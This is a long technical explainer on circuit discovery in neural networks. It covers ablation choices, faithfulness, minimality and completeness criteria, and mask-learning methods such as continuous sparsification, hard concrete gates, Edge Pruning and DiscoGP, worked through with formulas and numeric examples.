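# Finding faithful and minimal circuits with learned masks and continuous sparsification

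## Circuits, masks and the three tests of a good circuit

In neural network research, a circuit is a small part of a trained network that still reproduces the network's behaviour on some task when the rest is switched off. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that examines a trained model's weights and internal activations to work out which algorithms it has learned. Researchers found the earliest circuits in language models by hand. A newer approach freezes the model and trains a mask, a list with one on/off value per component, to keep the output on the task close to the original while switching off as many components as possible. Continuous sparsification is one way to train such a mask. How much researchers can learn from the finished mask about how the model computes depends on what counts as a component, what "off" means, and which tests the circuit has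 passed.

### The model as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer, or MLP, which works on each position separately. No component overwrites the output of an earlier one. Each takes as input the running sum of everything produced so far and adds its own output to that sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this out as

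y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_{i−1}),

where y_0 is the embedded input and f_i is the i-th component. Because every earlier output enters as a separate term, the model has a natural description as a computation graph. The components are its nodes, and an edge runs from j to i wherever the output of j is a term in the input of i. A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges.

The size of the graph depends on whether each node is a layer, an attention head or a neuron, from coarsest to finest. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Edges carry information that nodes miss, because two heads can both matter for a task while the connection between them does not. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024)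 instead uses neurons, defined as single coordinates of a module's output vector. Its model has six encoder layers with two modules each and six decoder layers with three, all of width 512, so a mask can switch 30 × 512 = 15,360 neurons on or off.

The field's standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A simple way to find the answer is to collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the raw score the model assigns to "Mary" minus the score for "John". GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and scores the right name higher 99.3% of the time. They traced the behaviour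 by hand to 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and the "Name Mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, still call IOI the most widely used task in circuit discovery.

### What "off" means

A mask m has one entry, or gate, for each component: 1 if the component is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. To run the circuit, one runs the whole frozen model and replaces activations along the way:

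z = m·z_x + (1 − m)·z̃

Here z_x is the component's natural activation on input x, and z̃ is the ablation value that replaces it when the component is off. For edges, the formula applies to each term in the sum that enters a node, so one component can receive a head's real output while another receives the ablation value. z_x is the activation in the current run, computed from inputs that may already contain ablation values, so it can differ from the activation in the intact model. Hanna and colleagues spell this out for the edge version.

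Three ablation values are common. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, because later components may depend on the average activation as a kind of constant offset, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Zero ablation is still a demanding test, because the circuit has to work without any contribution from the components outside it. Chen and colleagues use the word "sheaf" only for circuits that can do this.

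Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference dataset. This erases whatever varies across the dataset and preserves whatever is constant, so the choice of dataset matters. In every IOI sentence, one name occurs twice, and averaging over IOI sentences would preserve that information in the ablated heads. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

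Counterfactual ablation, also called resample or interchange ablation, replaces the component's activation with its activation on a different input. For IOI, that input might be the same sentence with "Sally" in place of the second "John". Defenders of this method point out that the replacement is a value the component actually takes on some input.

A toy model shows how the choice can change the verdict on a node. Let the output be max(0, a + b − 4). Node a produces 4 on every input. Node b produces 2 when the cue for the task is present and 0 on the counterfactual input, and the reference dataset contains equal numbers of both, so its mean is 1. With the cue present, the intact model outputs 2. Switching off one node at a time gives these outputs:

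| Node switched off | Zero | Mean | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Node a is essential under zero ablation, but with either of the other values it is unnecessary, and a search for a small circuit would drop it.

This has also happened in published work. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know the right circuit in advance. One Tracr model outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted an edge from the input to an attention head as part of this model's true circuit, and three search methods failed to recover that circuit fully. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the model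 uses this edge only for token positions, which are the same on every input. Zero ablation removes that positional information, but counterfactual ablation leaves it unchanged. When they ran all three methods on edges and took the edges needed under counterfactual ablation as the correct circuit, every method recovered it perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation value is part of the definition of the task. Zero ablation suits someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the components that make the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits someone interested only in the choice between names. Learned masks also depend on the ablation value. Mondorf and colleagues trained masks with zero and with mean ablation and obtained circuits of similar size but with notably different neurons.

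### Faithfulness, minimality, completeness

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit, and later work has kept the names while varying the formulas.

Faithfulness is how closely the model's output with only the circuit active matches the output of the full model M:

F = P( M(x), M(x | z = m·z_x + (1 − m)·z̃) )

P can be any measure that compares two outputs. Mondorf and colleagues use one minus a normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions that runs from 0 to 1, so that a perfect match scores 1. Wang and colleagues took the gap in average logit difference, which for their circuit was 0.46 out of 3.56, and reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. A common variant sets the scale by the empty circuit, in which every component is off:

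f = (v_circuit − v_empty) / (v_model − v_empty),

where v is the value of the task metric. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means that it matches the model on that metric.

Scores above 1 are possible. For example, GPT-2 small contains heads that push against the correct name in IOI, and leaving them out can raise the logit difference. The circuit then performs the task better than the full model does, but it describes the model less accurately. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that papers used "faithfulness" to mean either task performance or similarity to the full model. They split it into two metrics, one that rewards performance and one that penalises any departure from the full model. The second is the relevant one for studying how the model computes.

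Even with that settled, a faithfulness score means little without its metric and ablation value, because small changes in procedure can alter it. Miller and colleagues tested this by rescoring the hand-made IOI circuit. Ablating edges rather than nodes gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Counterfactual ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The average also hid wide variation between prompts, including a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

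Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing one could remove without losing faithfulness. In practice researchers look for a small circuit. Among a set C of candidate masks they prefer the one with the fewest gates on:

min over m in C of ‖m‖₁

For a mask of zeros and ones, ‖m‖₁ is the number of ones, and dividing it by the total number of components gives the kept fraction. Comparing the sizes of circuits built from different units requires a common measure. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a circuit-finding competition, describes the convention from MIB, which is to count edges. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and one of its d neurons counts as 1/d of those edges.

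Completeness means that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, including redundant parts. Wang and colleagues illustrate why this matters with an imaginary model that has two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel and joined by an OR. Either one alone is perfectly faithful, yet the model uses both. They test for completeness by removing the same set of nodes K from the circuit and the full model, then checking that the two still perform alike. If K is all of C₁, a circuit consisting only of C₁ can no longer do the task, while the full model still can because it has C₂.

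GPT-2 small has redundancy of roughly this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these "backup" heads to their circuit, but it still failed the hardest version of the test. A search for the most damaging K found sets of nodes whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference.

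The OR model also separates two readings of minimality. Wang and colleagues call a node necessary if removing it matters after some other set K has already gone:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large for some K,

where F now stands for the average logit difference and v for the node. By that standard C₁ and C₂ together are minimal, since every node of C₁ matters once C₂ is out. By the count of gates they are not, because half of them can go at no cost in faithfulness. A search that rewards only faithfulness and small size will therefore tend to return one copy of a duplicated mechanism and omit the other. The training objective of Mondorf and colleagues has this form, and they say plainly that their method does not guarantee completeness.

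### Searching without trying every mask

Each additional gate doubles the number of possible masks. The string-editing model that Mondorf and colleagues studied has 15,360 neurons, and so 2^15,360 possible masks, or about 10^4,624. Exhaustive search is therefore infeasible, and hardness results from complexity theory limit what smarter exact methods can do. Two alternatives to training a mask are widely used.

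Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) to imitate what researchers had been doing by hand. It starts with the full graph and removes edges one at a time, working from the output back towards the input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges in turn, replaces an edge's activation with its counterfactual value and runs the model again. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new output distribution departs from that of the full model. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC leaves it out permanently; otherwise, it restores the edge. On a task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier manual work had found.

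The procedure has to test every edge separately. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes the amount of computation as exponential in the number of nodes, but that looks like a slip. The published algorithm visits each edge once, so its steps grow linearly with the number of edges, as Bhaskar and colleagues say, and the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Even linear growth is a problem for CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges. The procedure is also greedy, and Conmy and colleagues report a case in which the order of removal affected the result. In the OR model, it would delete whichever copy it reached first and then keep the other, which would now be essential.

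Attribution patching replaces the separate tests with a single estimate from gradients. For an edge from u to v, Syed and colleagues compute

score = (z̃_u − z_u) · ∇_v L,

that is, the change in activation that ablation would cause, multiplied by the slope of the task metric L with respect to the input of v. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges at once, and the k edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit. The speed comes from treating a curve as a straight line. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between the scores and the measured effects of ablation (R² = 0.27), with the scores about twice too large.

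The estimate fails where the slope is zero. This rules out the KL divergence as the metric, because its slope is zero when the model is intact and the divergence is at its minimum. The estimate can also miss redundant parts. If either half of an OR is enough, a small change to one half may not move the output, and both halves can score near zero. Hanna and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the slope over five points on the line between the counterfactual input and the original one, and on many of their tasks the resulting circuits were more faithful. The scores still measure each edge's effect with the rest of the model intact, whereas in the finished circuit nearly all the other edges are off. Training a mask avoids that mismatch by adjusting all the gates together.

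## How continuous sparsification learns which activations to keep

The search for a mask starts from a quantity to minimise over all lists of zeros and ones:

L(m) + λ · (number of gates on)

L(m) is the loss when the model runs with mask m, so it is low when the circuit performs the task well. Each open gate adds the size penalty λ to the objective. If λ is 0.01, a component is worth keeping if removing it would raise the loss by 0.02, but not if removing it would raise the loss by only 0.005.

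Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss with respect to each adjustable number and moves that number a short way downhill. A gate that can only be 0 or 1 has no short way to move. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, got round this by giving each gate an adjustable real number s. One could set the gate to H(s), the step function that equals 1 when s is positive and 0 when s is negative. That leaves gradient descent no better off, because a step is flat on both sides of its jump and the slope is zero. So they replaced the step with a smooth curve of similar shape:

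m = σ(βs), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The sigmoid σ rises gradually from 0 to 1, and β controls how steep the rise is. (Papers call β a temperature or an inverse temperature.) For any s other than zero, σ(βs) approaches H(s) as β grows. The sum of the gates takes the place of the count. The objective becomes

min over s of L(σ(βs)) + λ · Σ_i σ(βs_i).

With β fixed at 1, gates could come to rest anywhere between 0 and 1. A gate at 0.3 would add only 0.3λ to the penalty, and the result would be a model running at part strength everywhere, which is not a circuit. With β fixed at 200, most gates would sit near 0 or 1 from the start, where the curve is nearly flat and training has little effect. Savarese and colleagues therefore begin at β = 1 and raise it during training on an exponential schedule,

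β_t = β_max^(t/T),

where t is the current step and T the last one. The only number left to choose is β_max. Over 500 epochs (passes through the training data) with β_max = 200, the steepness grows by about 1.07% per epoch. At the end, H(s) gives the mask.

### The slope of one gate

By the chain rule, the slope of the objective with respect to s_i is

g_i = βσ′(βs_i) · (∂L/∂m_i + λ), where σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)).

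Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of g_i from s_i. The factor in front of the bracket is always positive, so the sign of the bracket determines whether s_i rises or falls. A gate opens further only while doing so lowers the loss by more than λ per unit of gate (∂L/∂m_i < −λ). Otherwise it closes. If a component has no effect on the loss, ∂L/∂m_i = 0 and the penalty pushes its gate towards zero.

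The factor βσ′(βs_i) controls the speed, and it changes a great deal over a run. Take a gate with s = 0.05, β_max = 200 and 500 epochs, the settings that Mondorf and colleagues used for six of their ten string-editing tasks. Holding s still isolates the effect of the schedule:

| Epoch | β | Gate σ(βs) | Gradient factor βσ′(βs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.512 | 0.25 |
| 125 | 3.8 | 0.547 | 0.93 |
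| 250 | 14.1 | 0.670 | 3.1 |
| 324 | 31 | 0.825 | 4.5 |
| 375 | 53 | 0.935 | 3.3 |
| 450 | 118 | 0.997 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 200 | 0.99995 | 0.009 |

The gate goes from half open to fully open while s stays fixed. Its gradient factor climbs to about 4.5 near epoch 324, then falls far below its starting value. At the end, the same loss gradient with respect to the gate would move s nearly 500 times less than at the peak.

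In a real run, training changes s and the gates diverge. A gate that moves to s = 0.2 early in training reaches βs = 10 at epoch 369, and is then as firmly fixed as the gate in the table is at epoch 500. A gate at s = −0.2 is equally firmly off. A gate still at s = 0 has a factor of β/4, which grows to 50. Raising β therefore speeds up the gates that are still near zero and locks the ones that have moved away from it. In 32-bit arithmetic, an open gate locks completely once βs passes about 17, because its value rounds to exactly 1 and its computed slope is exactly zero. Savarese and colleagues warn that a larger β_max makes the slopes vanish earlier, and they recommend values of about 150 or 200. Too small a β_max leaves gates between 0 and 1 when training ends. Even with β_max = 200, a gate that finishes at s = 0.005 has a value of only 0.73, and rounding it to 1 changes the circuit after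 training.

Gates that settle early may exclude neurons that matter in the final circuit. At epoch 0 in the example, every neuron's activation is 51% its natural value and 49% its ablation value, so the slope ∂L/∂m_i measures what the neuron contributes to a half-ablated model, which resembles neither the intact model nor the finished circuit. A neuron that looks dispensable at this stage may become important as other gates close, but if its own gate is already far below zero, the gate reopens slowly or not at all. Training all the gates together therefore removes the mismatch in attribution patching only for gates that can still move when the circuit takes shape.

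### Why nobody can set the size in advance

λ is a price, and how many components are worth that price depends on the model and the task. Someone who wants a circuit with exactly 5% of the neurons has to run the search several times and adjust the settings between runs. Savarese and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no explicit control over size.

In their experiments, the starting value of s mattered more than λ. They trained an image classifier with λ anywhere from 0 to 10⁻⁸ and saw little change in size or accuracy. Changing the starting value of s between −0.3 and 0.3 had a strong and consistent effect, with higher values keeping more weights. They suggest a binary search over starting values for anyone who needs a particular size.

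If a gate receives almost no gradient, s stays where it began, and the rising β turns the gate fully on if s began above zero and fully off if it began below. The starting value therefore decides whether components that hardly matter are kept. Consider a useless neuron that starts at s = 0.05, with the penalty weight λ and the learning rate (the size of each step relative to the gradient) both at 10⁻⁴. Under plain gradient descent, the penalty alone would need more than half a million steps to bring s down to zero. Adam, a common optimiser that divides each step by a running average of the gradient's recent size, could do it in about 500, provided that noise from the loss did not swamp the small, steady gradient from the penalty. A component may therefore remain in the finished mask because it lowers the loss, or because the gradient was too small to remove it. Finding out which requires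 a further test, such as switching the component off in the finished circuit.

### From compression to frozen models

Savarese and colleagues wanted smaller networks. They trained the mask and the weights w together, multiplying each weight by its gate:

min over w and s of L(σ(βs)·w) + λ‖σ(βs)‖₁

They also searched for "winning tickets", small subnetworks that can match the original network's accuracy when trained alone from that network's initial weights. The search ran in rounds. At the start of each round, they reset β to 1 so that gates could change again, and reset s to its starting value for every weight that the previous round had not suppressed.

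Continuous sparsification could reduce ResNet-20, an image classifier, to 12.3% of its weights and still match the full network after retraining. The standard method, which repeatedly deletes the smallest weights, could only reduce it to 20.9%. On the larger ResNet-50, continuous sparsification kept 1.1% of the weights and reached 66.8% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, while a rival method that kept 1.0% reached 44.8%. The most important comparison for later work was with a method that draws a random mask at every training step. That method could remove 13.6% of the weights in ResNet-20 without losing more than two points of accuracy, while continuous sparsification could remove 94.4%.

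None of this explains how the original network computed anything, because the surviving weights had changed to suit the mask. Using the technique for interpretation requires keeping the original weights fixed.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) asked whether a network that has learned a two-part task handles each part in a separate place. In one task, the network sees four images, each containing two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the network has to pick out the fourth, which breaks this rule. A network could solve the task with separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", or with a single template for the combination.

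They froze the trained network and learned a mask over its weights, using a new version of the task in which only "inside" mattered. They then tested the subnetwork the mask kept on two sets of images, one where the odd image broke the "inside" part of the rule and one where it broke the "touching" part. They also inverted the mask to remove the subnetwork from the model, and ran both tests again. If the network has separate detectors, the subnetwork should do better on the first set and the rest of the model should do better on the second.

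They ran this on two image architectures and on BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, which they tested on grammatical agreement instead of shapes. In all 16 combinations of model, task and subroutine, the subnetwork's accuracy differed significantly between the two sets. After they removed the subnetwork, the difference was significant at the 5% level in 8 of the 16. They concluded that many models implement subroutines in separable subnetworks, though most do not divide the task perfectly.

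The second figure is more informative because training had already rewarded each subnetwork for performing its own subroutine and ignoring the other. But Lepori and colleagues had chosen each mask's settings, including the learning rate, the starting value and the layer where masking began, to maximise the difference after removal on validation data, so their control experiment is important. They repeated the procedure on randomly initialised networks, and three of the patterns from the trained models did not differ significantly from the random ones. One of the three came from a subroutine for counting shapes, which the researchers had already described as spread diffusely through the network. The other patterns did differ, and the evidence for separate subroutines is much stronger in those cases.

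Later that year, in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) changed the loss to find where a model computes a particular intermediate quantity, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They masked the weights of a single attention or MLP block, with one gate for each neuron's column of weights. The loss is lower when the block's outputs cluster by the chosen quantity, with singular subjects in one group and plural subjects in another. To score the resulting circuit, they took one output vector per class and assigned each new input to the class with the nearest vector. They also removed the circuit and observed how this impaired the model.

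The first test used a one-layer transformer trained to compute a² − b² modulo 113. Since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), the model could compute the answer from the squares or from the sum and difference. The masks for a² and −b² classified held-out inputs with 99% accuracy and kept about 53% of the block's parameters. The masks for a + b and a − b reached 1% accuracy and were empty. Removing the circuit for a² cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 0.8%. Other methods, including a direct intervention on the model's internal vectors, also indicated that it uses the squares.

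The empty masks are useful because they show that the search can return nothing when there is nothing to find. The settings probably helped, since Lepori and colleagues started these gates at s = 0, where even a slight push from λ can turn off a useless gate.

A second model, trained on a² + b, provided a harder test. The task doesn't involve b², yet ordinary probes (small classifiers trained to read a quantity from a model's activations) recovered it with 100% accuracy. Circuit probing scored 54.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance. But removing the supposed b² circuit also destroyed the model's performance. Damage after removal shows that the model relies on the masked weights, but researchers need the clustering score to tell whether those weights compute the quantity being tested.

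Lepori and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-2 small. Removing the subject-number circuit from the attention block of layer 6 made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while removing random sets of the same number of other neurons did not. They found no circuit for subject–verb agreement in the larger GPT-2 medium. They caution that in realistic models the method can provide evidence that a computation is present but cannot yet show that one is absent.

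### Moving the gates to activations

In both studies, an open gate lets a weight act and a closed gate sets it to zero. Mondorf and colleagues moved the gates from the weights to the activations, where a closed gate can substitute any ablation value. They also changed what the loss compares, training the mask to reproduce the frozen model's output, including its mistakes, rather than to find a skill or quantity that researchers chose. For the running question, the second change may matter more, because it makes the full model the standard.

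Their objective is

min over s of L_CE( M(x), M(x | z = σ(βs)·z_x + (1 − σ(βs))·z̃) ) + λ‖σ(βs)‖₁,

where L_CE is the cross-entropy between the output distributions of the full model and of the model with every activation blended by its gate. Because the model writes out a whole string, the comparison covers a sequence of output tokens, whereas most earlier circuit searches looked at a single predicted token.

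The paper describes the procedure in equations and settings and prints no pseudocode. The following is a reconstruction from those:

```
run the frozen model on all training inputs and store its outputs y_M
compute z̃ for each neuron: zero, or its mean over the task's inputs
set every s to its starting value, and β to 1
for epoch t = 1 to T:
    for each batch of inputs x:
        m ← σ(β·s)
        run the model with each activation set to m·z_x + (1 − m)·z̃,
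            which gives the output y_m
        loss ← cross-entropy(target = y_M, prediction = y_m) + λ·sum(m)
        update s by one gradient step; leave the weights alone
    β ← β_max^(t/T)
return H(s)
```

Training changes only s. For each task, Mondorf and colleagues trained on 16,000 examples, and they picked the learning rate, λ, β_max and the starting value by random search.

One step in their derivation needs correcting. They begin with the KL divergence, written in the direction D(y_m ‖ y_M), with the circuit's distribution first. They then argue that because y_M does not depend on s, minimising the divergence is the same as minimising the cross-entropy. Written out, the printed direction is

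D(y_m ‖ y_M) = Σ y_m log y_m − Σ y_m log y_M.

The first sum is the negative entropy of the circuit's output. It changes whenever s changes, so one cannot drop it. In the other direction,

D(y_M ‖ y_m) = Σ y_M log y_M − Σ y_M log y_m,

the first sum involves only the frozen model. It is a constant, and what remains is the cross-entropy with the full model's distribution as the target. The argument holds for this direction alone.

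The difference matters because dropping the entropy from the printed version would make training favour an overconfident circuit over a faithful one. Suppose the full model gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B 0.3. The loss would then be 0.61 for a circuit that matches these probabilities and 0.36 for one that puts all its probability on A. With the full model as the target, the loss is lowest when the circuit gives exactly 0.7 and 0.3. The slip is probably in the notation and not in the experiments, because standard cross-entropy software takes a target and a prediction, and Mondorf and colleagues store the full model's outputs before training, as one would for a target.

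### What changes when the gates act on activations

A gate on a weight can change what a neuron computes. If a neuron computes a − b, switching off its second weight makes it output a, a function that the original model never computed there. Gating every weight allows millions of such changes, and some of them may combine to solve the task in a new way. With a gate on its activation, a neuron can only compute its original function of whatever inputs reach it or output a constant once training has finished. There are also far fewer gates to search over, since the string-editing model has about 58 million parameters but only 15,360 neurons to gate. However, an activation mask does not show which of a neuron's incoming weights matter.

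The gate's slope also takes a more familiar form. A small increase in m moves the activation by z_x − z̃ per unit, and so

∂L/∂m = (z_x − z̃) · ∂L/∂z,

averaged over the training examples and added up over token positions. Apart from the sign, this is the attribution patching score. Attribution patching computes it once, with all the gates open. Mask training computes it again at every step, with the gates wherever they have got to, and compares it with λ each time.

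The formula also shows how the ablation value affects which neurons are kept. If a neuron's activation always equals z̃, the slope of the task loss with respect to its gate is zero, so the penalty pushes the gate closed. In their mean-ablation experiments, Mondorf and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over inputs from the task the mask was trained on, which Wang and colleagues had avoided doing for IOI. Every input for the copy task contains the instruction "copy", so the task loss does not favour keeping a neuron that registers this instruction with a steady activation. A copy circuit trained in this way can therefore be faithful and small but omit some of the neurons the model uses to recognise that it should copy.

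## Other ways to train an on/off mask

Continuous sparsification sets each gate without random sampling, usually to a fraction, and gradually pushes it towards 0 or 1 during training. Other methods sample the gates at random, or restrict them to exactly 0 or 1 throughout training. The methods also differ in their losses and ablation values, so two methods can return different circuits for reasons unrelated to how they train the gates.

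### Random gates that reach exactly 0 and 1

One method treats each gate as a biased coin and adjusts the biases to minimise the expected loss plus λ times the expected number of open gates. The expected number of open gates is the sum of their probabilities of being open. The expected loss is harder to minimise, because the result of a coin flip has no gradient with respect to the bias. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) replaces the coin with a "hard concrete" gate, a random number that shifts smoothly as training changes the bias, yet often lands on exactly 0 or 1.

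Each gate has one learned number, log α, and gets a new value at every training step:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute r = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/τ).
2. Stretch the result from the range (0, 1) to a wider range (γ, ζ): r̄ = r(ζ − γ) + γ.
3. Clip it: m = min(1, max(0, r̄)).

The temperature τ is a fixed number that divides the input to the sigmoid, whereas β in continuous sparsification multiplies it and rises during training. Without the stretch, r would never quite reach 0 or 1. With it, every value below 0 becomes 0 and every value above 1 becomes 1. The chance that a gate is not zero has a simple formula,

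P(m ≠ 0) = σ(log α − τ log(−γ/ζ)),

and the sum of these probabilities, multiplied by λ, is the size penalty.

With the usual stretch from −0.1 to 1.1, a temperature of 2/3 and log α = 0, the formula gives a probability of σ(0 + 0.667 × 2.398) = σ(1.60) = 0.83 that the gate is nonzero. The gate is therefore exactly 0 on 17% of draws and, by symmetry, exactly 1 on another 17%. On the remaining 66%, it is between 0 and 1.

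The noise also keeps gates from locking. A gate with log α = 5 is fully open on about 97% of draws, where clipping makes the gradient from the loss zero. On the other 3% or so, it lands between 0 and 1 and the loss can move it, whereas under continuous sparsification the loss can't move a gate once it has locked.

After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and set each gate to

m̂ = min(1, max(0, σ(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ)).

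The gate's value is still a fraction whenever log α lies between −2.4 and 2.4. This works for compression, because a network can multiply a weight by 0.5. But a circuit needs every gate to be zero or one, so methods that use these gates to find circuits have to add a rounding rule.

### Gates on edges, with a target size

Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, puts a hard concrete gate on each edge and uses counterfactual ablation. Each gate blends an earlier component's real and counterfactual outputs before the result is added to a later component's input. An ordinary transformer cannot compute this because all later components read the same running sum, so changing one term would change it for all of them. Edge Pruning therefore stores the earlier outputs separately and adds up a different mixture for each receiving component. This takes a lot of memory, and each run on CodeLlama-13B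 used 32 H100 GPUs.

(The paper's printed formula for the gate lacks the logarithm of u/(1 − u). Without it the noise would be positive on every draw and could only push gates open, so anyone implementing the method should use the version from Louizos and colleagues.)

The training loss is the KL divergence D(y_M ‖ y_m), with the full model's distribution first, plus a term that steers the size. If k is the current kept fraction of edges and k* is the target, that term is

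λ₁(k − k*) + λ₂(k − k*)².

Gradient descent adjusts the gates to lower the total, while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it. While too many edges are open, λ₁ grows and the penalty for each open edge increases. If the kept fraction drops below the target, λ₁ falls. The user therefore chooses the size and training finds the penalty strength, whereas continuous sparsification has the user choose the penalty strength, which then determines the size.

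The target starts at 1, with every edge kept, and falls in a straight line over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs usually end with slightly more edges than the target allows. To get very small circuits, Bhaskar and colleagues set targets that no circuit could meet, down to a kept fraction of −0.1 for GPT-2 small and −0.2 for CodeLlama-13B. They also found it hard to reach small sizes with edge gates alone, so they added a gate for each component that sends output and multiplied it by the gates on that component's outgoing edges. A single gate can then remove all those edges.

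Rounding the gates to 0 or 1 sets the circuit's exact size. Bhaskar and colleagues average all the gate values at the end of training, use that average as the share of gates to keep, and search for the threshold that rounds this share to 1. The threshold usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8. A different threshold can give a circuit of any size, but the further that size is from where the gates settled, the less the final circuit resembles anything the model ran during training.

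### Blocks, heads and neurons at once

An edge between two attention heads doesn't show which neurons inside them matter, and gating every edge between neurons would take far too much compute. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) keeps the hard concrete gates but puts them on nodes of several sizes: whole attention and MLP blocks, and the heads and individual neurons within them. GPT-2 small has about 55,000 of these gates, which are trained together.

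The method runs the original and the counterfactual input through the model side by side. At each layer, every gate blends the two activations, and the counterfactual run continues unblended to the next layer. Because the gates are on nodes, all later components can read the same blended sum, so the method avoids the long list of separate outputs that Edge Pruning needs. However, the finished mask does not show which surviving nodes pass information to each other.

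The objective is

(1 − λ)(L_KL + L_task) + λ · Σ P(m_i ≠ 0).

L_KL compares the circuit with the full model. L_task is zero once the correct answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by a set margin, and positive otherwise. The two terms conflict on prompts the full model gets wrong, because L_task rewards the circuit for doing better than the model. Haider and colleagues also normalise the size penalty within each level so that the roughly 46,000 gates on MLP neurons don't outweigh the 24 gates on blocks.

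At the end of training, a gate is set to 1 if log α > τ log(−γ/ζ), meaning it was more likely than not to be above zero. If a block's gate is off, everything inside the block is turned off too.

### Masks that are binary throughout training

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, avoid fractional gates altogether. Their method, DiscoGP, computes a random score for each gate from a learned number l and two uniform draws,

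r = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂))/τ),

and opens the gate if r is above 0.5. This is known as Gumbel-sigmoid sampling. Its noise has the same distribution as the noise in the hard concrete gate, so the two methods differ only in whether they round the score or stretch and clip it. After rounding, the gate is open with probability σ(l), whatever the temperature.

Rounding destroys the slope, and DiscoGP restores it with a device called a straight-through gradient:

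```
r ← random score, computed from l
m ← detach(step(r − 0.5) − r) + r
```

The function `detach` makes the software treat its contents as a constant when computing slopes. In the forward pass, the two copies of r cancel, and m is exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass, only the last r contributes, so the gate has the same slope as the smooth score.

Louizos and colleagues had rejected this method because its gradients are biased. For example, suppose opening a gate lowers the loss by 0.5, but all of the drop happens between m = 0.3 and m = 0.7. A binary gate is always 0 or 1, where the loss is flat, so its measured slope is zero on every draw. The penalty then closes the gate, even though opening it would lower the loss by 0.5. A hard concrete gate would sometimes take a value between 0.3 and 0.7, where the slope is not zero.

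DiscoGP trains gates on individual weights together with gates on edges, and a closed gate sets its weight or edge to zero. Like other weight masks, this can change what a neuron computes. Yu and colleagues minimise three losses at once:

L = L_faith + λ_c·L_complete + λ_s·L_sparse

The first loss is the negative log-probability that the circuit gives to the full model's top answer. Yu and colleagues prefer this to a KL divergence over the whole vocabulary because the KL divergence would penalise the circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task. But the loss doesn't account for the full model's confidence, so it favours an overconfident circuit.

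The sparsity loss is the average of σ(l) over the weights plus its average over the edges.

The completeness loss deals with what is left outside the circuit. DiscoGP inverts the mask, runs the remainder of the model, and compares its output with a uniform distribution over the K possible answers:

L_complete = − Σ_x Σ_k (1/K) · log p_rest(y_k | x)

With two possible answers, the loss is 0.69 per example if the remainder splits its probability evenly and 2.31 if it assigns 99% to either one. In the model with two identical sub-circuits joined by an OR, a mask containing only C₁ leaves C₂ in the remainder, where it still solves the task, so the loss is high. Adding C₂ to the mask lowers the loss.

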